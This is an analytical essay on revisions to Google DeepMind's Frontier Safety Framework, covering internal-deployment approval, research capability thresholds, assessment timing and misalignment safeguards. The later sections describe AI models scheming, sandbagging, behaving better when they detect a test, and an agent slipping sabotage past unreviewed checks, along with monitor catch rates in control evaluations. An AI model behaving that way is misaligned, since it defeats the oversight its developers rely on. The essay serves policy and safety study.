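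Version 3.1 still leaves some room for abuse. Google could run ten trials in succession, each with 500 new testers, and classify each one as small. The framework doesn't require Google to count them together, although a careful governance function would. The footnote also relies on the governance function to consider the worst that could happen with a model its colleagues are eager to try. Independent researchers can test a public model's safeguards and publish what they find, but they may not even know that a private trial is taking place.

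## Internal use for AI research: from large-scale to high-risk deployments

Under version 2.0, Google needed an approved safety case before it made a dangerous model generally available, but not before its own staff used the model. The gap mattered most for machine learning research, because Google's researchers are best placed to use a model that can speed up AI development.

In that version, Google DeepMind counted machine learning research as a misuse risk, alongside weapons and cyber attacks. It defined misuse as harm by "threat actors" who use a deployed or stolen model. It feared that a thief or hostile customer would use a Google model to build their own powerful AI, so it recommended stricter security for the two research CCLs than for the others.

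A thief would also need a lot of computing power and skilled staff to benefit much from such a model, and Google already has both. Suppose Google had trained a model in 2025 that could double the pace of AI development. Once a council had approved the response plan and Google had secured the weights, it could have used the model in every research team without an approved safety case.

In a list of future work at the end of version 2.0, Google wrote that models at the research CCLs might require measures beyond security and deployment mitigations, so that safety measures and social institutions could keep adapting as AI development sped up. This concern goes beyond theft or misuse, because even if Google used such a model carefully, regulators and other companies might have months to respond to changes that would once have taken years.

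Version 3.0 has no list of future work. Google partly addressed the problem in that version by extending its review of deployment mitigations to some internal use. A safety case can show that a model is under control but can do little to help institutions outside Google keep up.

### The two research thresholds

Google rewrote both research CCLs in version 3.0 and kept the new wording in version 3.1.

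| | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower CCL | The model can substantially accelerate AI progress, or has done so, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | Google or others have used the model to accelerate AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than historical rates |
| Higher CCL | The model can fully automate AI research and development at a cost that competes with people who use AI tools | The model can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost |

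The lower CCL no longer gives a doubling as an example or sets a fixed period of comparison. Its phrase "historical rates" allows comparison with either a fixed period or the previous year. If the pace of progress rises by 30% a year, it will be about 2.2 times the original pace after three years, but the increase over the previous year will never exceed 30%.

Google also removed the word "can" from the lower CCL. In version 2.0 a model reached this CCL if it was able to accelerate AI development, whether or not anyone had used it that way. Now it reaches the CCL only after its use has had that effect. This is a problem for a rule about internal deployment, because Google may have to use a model intensively before that use becomes subject to review.

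Google can avoid the problem by acting on a forecast. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind commits to determining whether a model "has met or will meet" a CCL, and an alert threshold should give some warning. If its staff conclude that a new model is likely to accelerate research substantially, they can write the safety case before deploying it, instead of deploying it first to measure the effect.

An advantage of the new wording is that Google can check it against its own records. For the weapons CCL, Google has to allow for attackers who try harder than its testers to draw out a dangerous ability. But Google does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does, so it may judge the research CCLs partly by its own progress. This is reasonable, since a company's research teams will probably learn how useful a model is before artificial tests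 show it. However, outsiders cannot see most of those records, and the result depends on how Google measures progress.

The higher CCL is also ambiguous because "any team" could mean that the model can replace at least one team or that it can replace every team. An agent that did all the work of a team that cleans training data might meet the first test even if it could not design a new model architecture. The second reading fits the phrase better and is closer to version 2.0, which referred to the whole research process.

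The cost condition also keeps some models below the higher CCL. An agent that used $50 million of computing power to do the work of a team that costs $5 million a year would not meet the condition, because the costs would not be comparable. A company in a hurry might still pay that price, and the agent's work would pose the same risks as if it had cost less.

Google does not appear to think it has come close to fully automating AI research. According to headings in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and people remain involved although the company is automating some components. A rule covering only models at the research CCLs would therefore probably not have applied to Argon.

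### Version 3.0 and large-scale internal use

In version 3.0, Google gave machine learning research its own section. For a model at either research CCL, the governance function now had to approve the safety case before any "large scale internal" deployment as well as before external deployment. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* named the wider oversight of internal deployments as one of the main changes.

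Version 3.0 was stricter but narrower than version 1.0, which had suggested only monitoring and logging for such deployments. The monitoring in version 1.0 would have applied to a model at any CCL for which Google chose Deployment Level 2. The new rule covered only the research CCLs, so Google's staff could still use a model at the weapons CCL without this review.

Google reasoned that a model able to accelerate AI progress may be better at undermining human control, and that companies may have an incentive to deploy it more widely, which raises the risk. It added that outsiders could misuse such a model to build other powerful models. Flynn and colleagues also wrote that these models could act in ways nobody had directed, and that AI developers would probably build them into their process for developing and deploying AI.

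These risks can reinforce one another. For example, a research team might start by letting a model suggest changes to its training code, with a person checking each one. If the suggestions are good, the team will want more of them, and checking will soon take up most of its time. Somebody then lets the model make small changes unchecked, and other teams ask to do the same. After a year, the model might be writing much of the code that trains its successor, while the people who could spot a harmful change have moved on to other work. A framework that covers only threat actors would miss this, because it can happen without anyone having bad intentions.

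The safeguards for research CCLs differ from the refusals and account bans Google uses against misuse. Google may limit a model's tools and permissions, monitor its actions and refer suspicious cases to staff, audit its work, and train it to behave as intended. The safety case must cover internal and external use, and the safeguards should be hard for outsiders and the model itself to bypass. For example, Google might argue that its agents can propose changes to training code but cannot approve them, that a monitor flagged 48 of the 50 acts of sabotage staged by red-teamers, and that staff look into every flag within an hour.

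Google left "large scale" undefined, so it is unclear whether users are the right thing to count. If 20,000 employees each ask a model one question a week, while a team of ten runs 10,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, the company-wide service has 2,000 times as many users. But the team's agents take 70 million actions a week, 3,500 times the number of questions the employees ask. If Google had counted users, the safety case might have covered the less important deployment.

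Others had called attention to internal use before Google changed its rule. In April 2025 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment. It examined how a company could lose control by unknowingly using a scheming model, one that hides its real aims, to automate AI research or even replace its safety researchers. The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July, and the template that METR (2025) based mainly on the Code's safety chapter covers a developer's own use of a model. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use in their frameworks. It passed the legislature in mid-September and became law a week after version 3.0 appeared. Google did not name any of these as the reason for its new rule. Apollo Research had given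 Google input on version 2.0, and Google uses the EU's term "systemic risk" in a passage on updates in version 3.0, but neither fact shows what led to the change. Flynn and colleagues credited work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice.

### Version 3.1 and high-risk internal use

Seven months later, Google DeepMind replaced "large scale internal" with "high-risk internal" throughout the rule. The glossary in version 3.1 defines a high-risk internal deployment as a release to Google employees only, for uses "with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". Its two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning research and development.

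In version 3.1, whether Google needs approval for an internal deployment depends on what staff use the model for, rather than on how widely they use it, which was the test in version 3.0. Staff could still consider a deployment's scope when they estimate the remaining risk, so they may ask for stronger safeguards if a high-risk use is also a large one.

None of the six entries in the list of changes at the end of version 3.1, which Rijo goes through one by one, mentions the replacement or refers to internal deployments. The note that Google added in April 2026 to its announcement of version 3.0 covers only the TCLs and the fuller account of risk management. A reader would have to compare the two versions to find out that the rule for internal deployments had changed.

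"Large-scale" and "high-risk" do not cover the same deployments. A company-wide tool for drafting emails is a large-scale deployment but probably not a high-risk one. For a model at a research CCL, the change removed an approval that version 3.0 required. Google may have seen the new term as a clarification and thought that the entry about the glossary covered it, but the difference between the terms makes that harder to accept.

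In another respect, Google widened the rule, which now applies to models that have reached the TCL for stealth and situational awareness as well as those at the research CCLs. The rule could now cover models much sooner. Google's list of thresholds that Gemini 4 Argon might be approaching, which thezvi quotes, includes this TCL but no research CCL. The governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable before a high-risk internal deployment of a model at the TCL.

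The definition does not fit the TCL well, because an internal deployment is high-risk only if it could enable a severe scenario. A use that could lead to significant harm, but not a severe scenario, would not qualify, even if Google is tracking the model because of that harm.

Google does not say who decides whether a use is high-risk. That decision comes before the review, so if a team classifies its own project as ordinary use, the governance function may never hear of it. The words "potential to enable" could apply to most engineering work, since almost any code that runs in Google's data centres could matter to an attacker. A busy employee could still treat the two examples as a complete list.

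### Three deployments under both versions

The two wordings give different results. In each of the following cases, the model has reached the lower research CCL, Google has secured the weights to the recommended level, and only Google employees can use the model.

| Deployment | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant for all engineers | Approval needed | Approval needed for AI research and security work if the assistant automates it; unclear for other work |
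| Agent that changes security systems for a team of 20 | Probably no approval needed | Approval needed |
| Fleet of agents that run training experiments | Depends on whether Google counts people or agents | Approval needed |

A coding assistant available to every engineer is a large-scale deployment by almost any measure, so Google would have needed an approved safety case for it under version 3.0. Under version 3.1, whether it needs one depends on whether Google assesses the tool as a whole or each use of it. Some engineers will use the assistant to write training code or repair login systems, which are close to Google's examples of high-risk deployments. Others will use it to fix the layout of a calendar. Google could treat the whole assistant as high-risk because of the first group, or require approval only for that group. It could also argue that the assistant helps people with research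 but does not automate it.

Google already uses its newest models in this way. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google said its engineers used Argon for daily tasks such as debugging, moving large codebases between systems and designing algorithms. Few people outside Google had access at that point. Designing algorithms could be ordinary engineering or machine learning research, depending on the algorithm's purpose, so even a list of approved tasks would leave it unclear whether some uses count as AI research.

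Using an AI assistant for ordinary engineering can still cause harm. If 30,000 engineers each accept ten suggestions a day, the assistant makes 300,000 changes a day to Google's code. If one change in a million contained a deliberate flaw, a new flaw would appear about every three days, spread across products that billions of people use. Under version 3.0, this risk would have gone to a governance body, but under version 3.1 Google may have left it to the team that runs the assistant.

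The security team's case has the opposite result. Twenty people are few for a company of Google's size, so their agent would probably not have counted as a large-scale deployment. But if it rewrote the rules that determine which employees and programs can read model weights, one mistake or deliberate change could expose every Google model and disable the logs that would reveal the change. Google's other safeguards depend on these systems. Version 3.1 clearly covers the agent, because building internal security infrastructure is one of its examples, and it would be odd to exclude changes to existing infrastructure.

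Whether Google needs approval depends, however, on the kind of CCL that the model has reached. Google requires deployment mitigations for the misuse CCLs only when it releases a model externally, so it would not need approval if the security team's model had reached the cyber CCL but neither a research CCL nor the stealth TCL. A security team might choose this kind of model.

Some agents work on systems that are neither security infrastructure nor AI research. The Indian Express also described a demonstration in which a team of Argon agents found and applied ways to save memory across Google's data centres, freeing more than 300 tebibytes. An agent with permission to change software across the data centres could do serious damage, so the definition might well cover it, though Google's two examples leave this unclear.

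The fleet of agents shows most clearly why headcount is a poor measure of a deployment's risk. Six researchers might supervise 5,000 agents that propose experiments, train small models and decide what to try next. Google could have called this a deployment to six people under version 3.0, but under version 3.1 it counts as automating machine learning research, and Google needs approval however many people supervise the agents.

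In both versions, Google requires deployment mitigations for the research CCLs only for the named kinds of deployment, "not further development". This exemption is ambiguous for training experiments, which are development in the everyday sense. It makes most sense if it covers work that people do on a model, such as training and testing it, and not work that the model does on other models. The two can overlap, because Google treats versions from the same original training run as one model. If the agents fine-tune a later version of themselves, Google is deploying the model and developing it further at the same time. Exempting such cases would greatly weaken the glossary's example, so the stricter reading, which requires mitigations, is the better one. Google has not confirmed this reading.

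Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind reportedly said that AI agents directly control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini and use it for experiments, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026). In some parts of the research process, models test hypotheses, build and train experimental models, and evaluate the results. He expected the agents' share of the computing power to grow, but Google has no fully automatic process for producing the next Gemini. The blog is a second-hand source and gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the agents control 1% of the computing power or 30%.

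If such a fleet made AI progress much faster, that speedup would bring the model to the lower research CCL while the agents were already running. Google requires approval before a deployment, but it does not explain in either version whether it would have to stop one that began before the model reached the CCL. It could pause the agents until the governance function had reviewed a safety case, or let them continue while its staff wrote one. A pause would interrupt valuable work.

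### What each wording gains and loses

The high-risk wording better covers small teams with powerful permissions, which are probably the more urgent cases. A model trying to escape control, or an engineer making a careless decision, can do the most damage where the model has access to security systems or to the training of its successors. The wording also means Google doesn't have to write safety cases for low-risk uses.

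The large-scale wording is better at catching harm that builds up from many small uses, none of which looks dangerous on its own. It also leaves less to the judgement of the team that wants to use the model, since even an honest manager can misjudge a project's risk more easily than whether 30,000 people have access to a tool. Google limited this second advantage by not publishing a numerical threshold for "large-scale".

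Both wordings are hard to apply to deployments that change over time. A pilot can grow from 50 users to 5,000 without anyone deciding that it has become large-scale. An assistant that Google introduced for ordinary programming can end up automating experiments because a researcher connected it to a training cluster. Google could see the growth in usage records, but it would have to look at what people were doing with the model to notice the change in purpose.

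Google could have required approval for internal deployments that are either large-scale or high-risk. This rule would have covered all three cases, provided that Google counted the assistant's users. It would have added a modest amount of work at first, because few models would have reached a research CCL and one safety case could cover a company-wide assistant. The work would grow later, since the successors of a model that has reached a CCL will usually reach it too, and eventually almost every new internal tool might need a review. That is a good reason to exempt uses such as drafting emails, but a weaker reason to drop scale as a test altogether, especially for tools that write code.

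## When a model is assessed, and whether that comes before internal use

Google's rule on internal use covers only models that have reached a research CCL or the TCL for stealth. Google therefore has to test a model for these levels before employees start using it for AI research or security work, or the approval will come too late.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind sets conditions for a model when "the inherent risk assessment indicates" that it has reached a CCL. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards are applied. Google DeepMind accepts a model without further conditions if the assessment indicates that it has reached neither a CCL nor a TCL. An unassessed model fits neither case, so it is unclear whether staff may use it for high-risk work.

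### What sets off an assessment

Only version 1.0 had a numerical schedule. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that refines a model after its initial training. Effective compute combines a model's size, data, algorithms and computing power using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models to describe how performance grows with such inputs. For example, if a new model uses three times as much computing power as its predecessor and better algorithms get twice as much out of each unit, effective compute rises sixfold and a test is due, assuming the two gains simply multiply. Google estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large.

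This schedule did not depend on when Google released a model, and tests would have come sooner if research sped up. For example, if computing power doubled and algorithms became three times as efficient every year, effective compute would rise sixfold in 12 months. If AI tools then doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would become nine times as efficient each year, and the sixfold rise would take about seven months. But Google had only "aimed" to keep this schedule, and it dropped the numbers in version 2.0.

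In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", which could mean every month or every year. It also intended to test any of them that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier models and, "where appropriate", to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind tied the assessment to the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Google would also assess later versions of the model if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, until it retired the model or deployed a more capable one. To notice such gains, it would run less resource-intensive evaluations, including automated benchmarks, for example at the end of the original training run or of later fine-tuning.

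Version 3.1 places the full assessment, which it calls a "critical capability assessment", "prior to" a model's first external deployment. The wording in version 3.0 was only "for", which left the order unclear. Google now repeats the full assessment for later versions of a model only if the gain in capability is material and Google also believes the gain could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks, a narrower condition than before.

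The new sentence also covers only the "external deployment of subsequent versions", whereas version 3.0 referred to subsequent versions in general. If Google released a model and three months later built a much stronger version for its own researchers, the wording of version 3.0 would require a further assessment. Under version 3.1, Google would only have to check whether the model had changed materially, using information such as its size, origin and benchmark scores. It might add light versions of its dangerous-capability tests, but the full assessment could wait until the stronger version was released externally.

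### Five months inside the company

Suppose Google finishes the original training of a new model at the end of February 2027. Its researchers and engineers start using the model on 1 March, partly to write training code and run experiments. Google keeps fine-tuning the model, gives staff a clearly better version on 15 April and releases it to the public on 1 August. Nobody outside Google uses it before then. The model has four times the effective compute of its predecessor, which Google tested and found to be below every alert threshold.

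| Version | Tests due before staff start on 1 March | Tests due from March to July | Deadline for the full tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None, because the rise is less than sixfold | One round after three months of fine-tuning | About 1 June |
| 2.0 | Only if Google expects an exceptional jump | "Regular" tests, on dates that Google chooses | None |
| 3.0 | None | Capability evaluations, perhaps after the April update | The public release on 1 August |
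| 3.1 | None | A check for material changes after the April update | Before the public release on 1 August |

Under version 1.0, staff would use the model for three months before it was tested, though its predecessor's results would offer some protection. Google's early warning tests had a margin of a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning, so if the predecessor did not trigger them, a fourfold rise should not take the next model to a CCL. But this model uses up most of the compute margin, and by June it has used up the fine-tuning margin as well. Google did not explain how to combine the two.

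Under version 2.0, Google could test the model in July and still describe its testing as regular. If the test showed that the model had reached a critical capability level, that would not by itself stop internal use, because only general availability required an approved safety case.

The gap is a bigger problem under versions 3.0 and 3.1, because some internal uses need approval. If the model has already reached a research CCL by 1 March, the researchers need approval from that day. But the only full assessment with a fixed deadline might not take place until late July. Google could then discover that its staff had used the model for almost five months without the required approval, even though it had kept to its testing schedule.

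The approval rule arguably implies an earlier test, because a company that promises to review certain models must make a reasonable effort to identify them. This is the better reading, and Google may follow it in practice, but the framework does not explicitly require the earlier test.

The deadline also moves with the release date. If Google delayed the release until November because the safeguards against outside misuse were not ready, the full assessment could wait until November too, and the company's own researchers would have used the model for eight months without one. A trial with outsiders in May would bring the deadline forward, unless Google used its exception for trusted testers.

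Internal use before public release is normal practice. The Indian Express reported that engineers were using Gemini 4 Argon daily, and they had the model before the public did. General availability followed on 13 October 2026, according to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies. Thezvi quotes Google as writing that it had evaluated Argon "as outlined in the Framework". The framework does not require testing before internal use, so this doesn't establish that the tests came before the engineers used the model.

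### A threshold that depends on past use

Since version 3.0, the lower research CCL has been defined only by what has already happened, so testing earlier would not be enough to judge a model before anyone has used it. Google's staff could do this under the earlier wordings, which were "could" in version 1.0 and "can or has been used" in version 2.0.

In the example, researchers might spend March connecting the model to their tools. By May they are running more experiments, and in June they find a better training method, which they use for the next model. That model finishes training in October. Until then, Google can't compare its results with the earlier trend and ask how much of the improvement came from AI help. The first model may have been able to accelerate research since March, but no test in March could have shown that it had.

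Under this definition, whether a model reaches the CCL also depends partly on the decision that the CCL is supposed to inform. A very capable model would never reach the CCL if Google kept it away from research and nobody else used it for research, but the same model might if Google gave it to every research team.

There is a good argument for looking at results, because Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", and a test of the model alone could mislead. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a research project, and waiting for experiments and interpreting them takes up the rest. A model that wrote all the code instantly would shorten the project by 30% and make the team about 1.4 times as fast. It might get a perfect score on a coding test and still fall well short of doubling the pace of research.

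That argument supports using records as evidence, but not removing "can". Under version 2.0, Google could already consult its records, and could also act on a forecast when records were not yet available. A precautionary threshold has to allow for some guesswork, because its purpose is to prompt preparation before the effect occurs.

Google can confirm that a model has reached the lower research CCL only after use, but it could test for the higher one beforehand, because a model reaches that level when it "can" fully automate a team's work. Google could give the model a project that one of its teams finished last year and compare the quality and cost of the results before allowing wider use. However, Google's models will probably reach the lower level first.

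### How much warning Google would have

In addition to the assessment before release, Google says in version 3.0 that it conducts "aspects" of its risk assessment at various moments before and after deployment. In version 3.1, it says it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development, on various versions of a model. Google argues that this lets it monitor a model's capabilities throughout the model's life.

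In the example, Google could therefore run its dangerous-capability tests in February. But the words "aspects" and "as appropriate" let Google decide which tests to run and when. If it ran none before July, an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken its commitment. frontierrisk criticised version 3.1 more broadly for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

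Alert thresholds offer more protection. In the example, the predecessor was below all of them, so if Google set them well, the new model should not reach a CCL before its own assessment. For capabilities that Google can test directly, such as help with cyber attacks, this protection could last through the five months of internal use.

The margin between an alert threshold and its CCL has to last until the next assessment, and Google may not know how far away that is when it sets the threshold. A margin meant for six months is too short if the release slips by three. The glossary in version 3.1 describes alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. Faster research shortens the margin further, since six months of progress takes three if the pace doubles. Google says that it may test more often or adjust its thresholds when this happens, but it would first have to notice the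 change in pace.

An alert leads only to a response plan and does not make internal use subject to approval. Google applies safeguards "where appropriate" before a model reaches a CCL. Version 3.1 omits version 3.0's commitment to determine whether a model "will meet" a CCL. Google can still act on a forecast, but it has less explicit reason to require a safety case based on one.

In version 3.0, Google added that it could use information about its own progress, rather than test scores, to define an alert threshold for the research CCLs. Version 3.1 still allows this under broader wording, which lets alert thresholds draw on expert assessments and "other sources of information".

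Google's assessment of Argon is an example of such information. It drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes that staff fully delegated to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Google also tracks Gemini's improvement with an index based on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google rated the risk of AI accelerating AI research as low for now.

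These measures are useful because they track what AI does in real work, and some of them could give early warning. If the share of fully delegated changes jumped from 12% to 50% in two months, Google would have good reason to review its internal use even if the index had not moved. The index gives a weaker warning. It rose about 30% faster after April, but Google could not distinguish this from chance. It also measures finished models, so any help that researchers got from Argon would show up only in later models.

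The cause of a change can also be unclear. Argon scored above the index's trend, and Google attributed this to more investment and computing power rather than to AI speeding up research. That may be correct, but Google will probably increase its spending and its use of AI agents at the same time again. Co-founder Sergey Brin said the same month that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. To decide whether a model has reached the CCL, Google would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without that help.

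Much therefore depends on how honestly the company interprets its own data. thezvi wrote that broad assessments of this kind work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail where the people in charge want only the appearance of safety. To thezvi, the three major laboratories' decisions had seemed reasonable so far, but none of them was willing to commit to anything.

Google could close most of the gap with procedures it already has. It could run the light versions of its dangerous-capability tests on every new frontier model before staff use it for AI research or security work, and run the full assessment if the results came near an alert threshold. For the acceleration CCL, it could give the model to a few teams first, measure how much faster they work, and estimate the effect of wider use before allowing it. The estimate would be uncertain, but the governance function would have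 it before most researchers depended on the model.

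## Misalignment safeguards for internal use

Google's research CCLs measure how much a model speeds up AI development. A separate part of the framework covers models that might undermine human control, regardless of how good they are at research.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind called this danger "deceptive alignment" and defined it as the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control over AI systems". It did not say how likely this was. The new strand covered most of the advanced risk that version 1.0 had listed under autonomy. Since version 3.0, Google has used the broader term "misalignment", which usually means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google limits the term to certain scenarios, which in version 3.0 involved general-purpose AI agents that may be misaligned and could become hard to control.

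The strand depends on two abilities. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. Stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. For example, a coding agent shows situational awareness if it infers from old records that nobody reviews a certain kind of change, and stealth if it then gets past the usual checks with a change that its supervisors would have rejected.

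### The two instrumental reasoning levels

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 set two CCLs for "instrumental reasoning", a term Google did not define but that roughly means working out the steps that serve a goal. A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without added safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. It reaches Level 2 when Google cannot detect or rule out that risk even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

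Both levels depend on what Google can rule out, so missing evidence counts against the model. Level 2 also depends on the quality of the monitoring, so the same model could reach it with a poor monitor but not with a good one.

Version 2.0 included "control evaluations", in which red-teamers test whether the safeguards would catch a model that was trying to misbehave. For example, a safety case might require the monitor to catch 95% of staged attempts. Monitoring would be adequate for a model if the monitor caught 190 of its 200 attempts, but the next model would have reached Level 2 if the monitor caught only 120 of 200.

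### Monitoring in versions 2.0 and 3.0

For Level 1, version 2.0 proposed an automated monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting. Google called this "an effective mitigation" and proposed using it in "high-stakes deployments" where the model might well undermine human control. It did not specify whether these were internal or external, so the phrase could have covered a customer's agent in a power company as well as Google's own agents. Elsewhere in the document, Google wrote only that monitoring "may be applied" to models at Level 1.

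Google also expected developers to write safety cases that would hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". A developer could argue either that the model was incapable of this or that a control evaluation had shown the monitoring to be good enough. Google proposed no safeguard for Level 2 and left the problem to future research.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind specified where monitoring could be used but weakened the proposal. It wrote that monitoring "may be applied in high-stakes internal deployments" and now called it "one possible mitigation". It described the whole section as "illustrative only", recommended no security level and set no criteria for accepting the risk. It also removed the passage on safety cases and control evaluations. A model at Level 1 needed an approved safety case for large-scale internal use only if it had also reached a research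 CCL.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that Google took this approach because it considered the research CCLs a more mature way to manage misalignment risk, and tests of stealth and situational awareness too new to support firm criteria. Caution about the tests is reasonable, but a model that was mediocre at research and good at hiding its actions would have fallen outside the binding rules.

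### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case of the first kind, which argued that the model was incapable. They sought to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by hiding its real aims. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
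2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The first premise rests on an analysis of three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions) and on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

For the second premise, the researchers tested whether the model could pursue a goal by devious or unexpected means. In one stealth test, it works as a customer support agent and can handle requests faster by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks its work and penalises violations, so the model has to work out how the checks operate to get the best score. In one situational awareness test, the model must write a long answer although its settings allow only short ones, and it succeeds only if it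 notices the limit and changes the setting. These tests measure what a model can do when told to, and give little evidence of what it would choose to do.

Google later ran the same tests on Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges, although the model's report lists five stealth tests in one place and four in another. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models overall, but it was clearly better on two awareness tests and much worse on one stealth test. Google concluded that the model had not reached Level 1.

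Because severe harm is supposed to require both abilities, Google only needs to show that a model lacks one. If Google were 95% sure that a model lacked the stealth ability, the chance that it had both could not exceed 5%, however aware it was. But the argument also depends on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. If Google were only 70% sure of that premise, the argument would guarantee only 65% confidence that the model could not cause severe harm.

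The safety case also sets a higher bar for stealth than Level 1, which requires a model to get round "basic" oversight. The safety case concerns the skill of the best human deceivers, so if the first premise is right, a model could reach Level 1 and still be unable to cause severe harm.

### What outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) challenges the first premise more than the others. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, using a method from safety-critical engineering. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft.

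They looked for cases of severe harm that had required little stealth, including two in which a single faulty change got through ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

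CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss fell short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they do not show that a saboteur would have gone unnoticed. But a saboteur might need only one harmful change to pass review and would not have to stay hidden afterwards, so it is doubtful that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans.

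The reviewers also found the comparison with employees weak. AI systems work faster and in greater numbers, and they can produce more output than people can realistically check. Copies of a model can also fail in the same way at the same time.

On the second premise, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests overlapped more than one would expect from their number. Google also had not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly. More tests of the same kind would not easily answer this objection, because a model able to sandbag could fail those too.

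Three omissions limit what readers can learn from the case about internal use. Google did not define severe harm. It said the case applied to "internal deployment" without specifying whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, whose work includes Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise.

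They held the case to the standard they would expect for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the case was an exercise. They praised it as more explicit than most public justifications for deploying AI models, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. One of their complaints will matter more with time, because developers are working to increase situational awareness, which makes models more useful. A safety case based on a lack of situational awareness needs to specify which results would invalidate it.

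### The tracked level in version 3.1

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind turned Level 1 into the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, with almost the same wording. Version 3.0 had classed these abilities as critical, which by definition meant a risk of severe harm, while a TCL carries a risk of significant but not severe harm. Google does not explain the change, but it could be justified by arguing that severe harm requires much greater stealth.

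The rules became stricter despite the lower classification. When a model reaches the TCL, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment, taking into account high-risk internal deployments (those that could enable severe threat scenarios). If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without further safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, it "will" apply them. Google does not say how often it will make these assessments.

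The TCL still triggers less than a research CCL does.

| | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Research CCLs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before external or high-risk internal deployment | Needed | Needed |
| Safety case | Not needed | Needed |
| Alert threshold to give early warning | None | Yes |
| Recommended security for the weights | None; Google judges whether existing security is adequate | Level 3 or 4 |
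| Telling governments about an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | No stated aim | Google aims to share relevant information |

In a footnote to its definition of safety cases, Google refers readers to one by Phuong and colleagues on stealth and situational awareness. Version 3.1 of the framework no longer requires a safety case for either.

Version 3.1 removed Level 2, but its list of changes omits this. A model that can defeat monitoring now falls under the same TCL as one that monitoring would catch, unless it has also reached a research CCL. Google can still consider this difference, because its assessments may take into account its defences against misaligned models. But the framework no longer has a threshold for when monitoring, Google's main safeguard, stops working.

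### Accepting a model because of its tendencies

Google can accept the risk of a model at the TCL if it judges either that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make significant harm a material risk. Propensities are what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Under the second option, Google could approve a high-risk internal deployment without relying on any monitoring.

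This departs from version 2.0, in which safety cases had to assume that the model was trying to undermine control. The change has some merit, because a capable model with no inclination to deceive is less dangerous than one that has it, and a company that made the old assumption about every capable model would spend a lot of effort guarding against harmless ones.

But tendencies are hardest to measure in models that have reached this level, because a model that can work out its circumstances may realise it is being tested and behave better than usual. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reported that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated tester tried harder to provoke them. When the models recognised a scenario as a test, they typically acted more safely, but sometimes less safely. Gemini 3 models also showed notably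 more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models.

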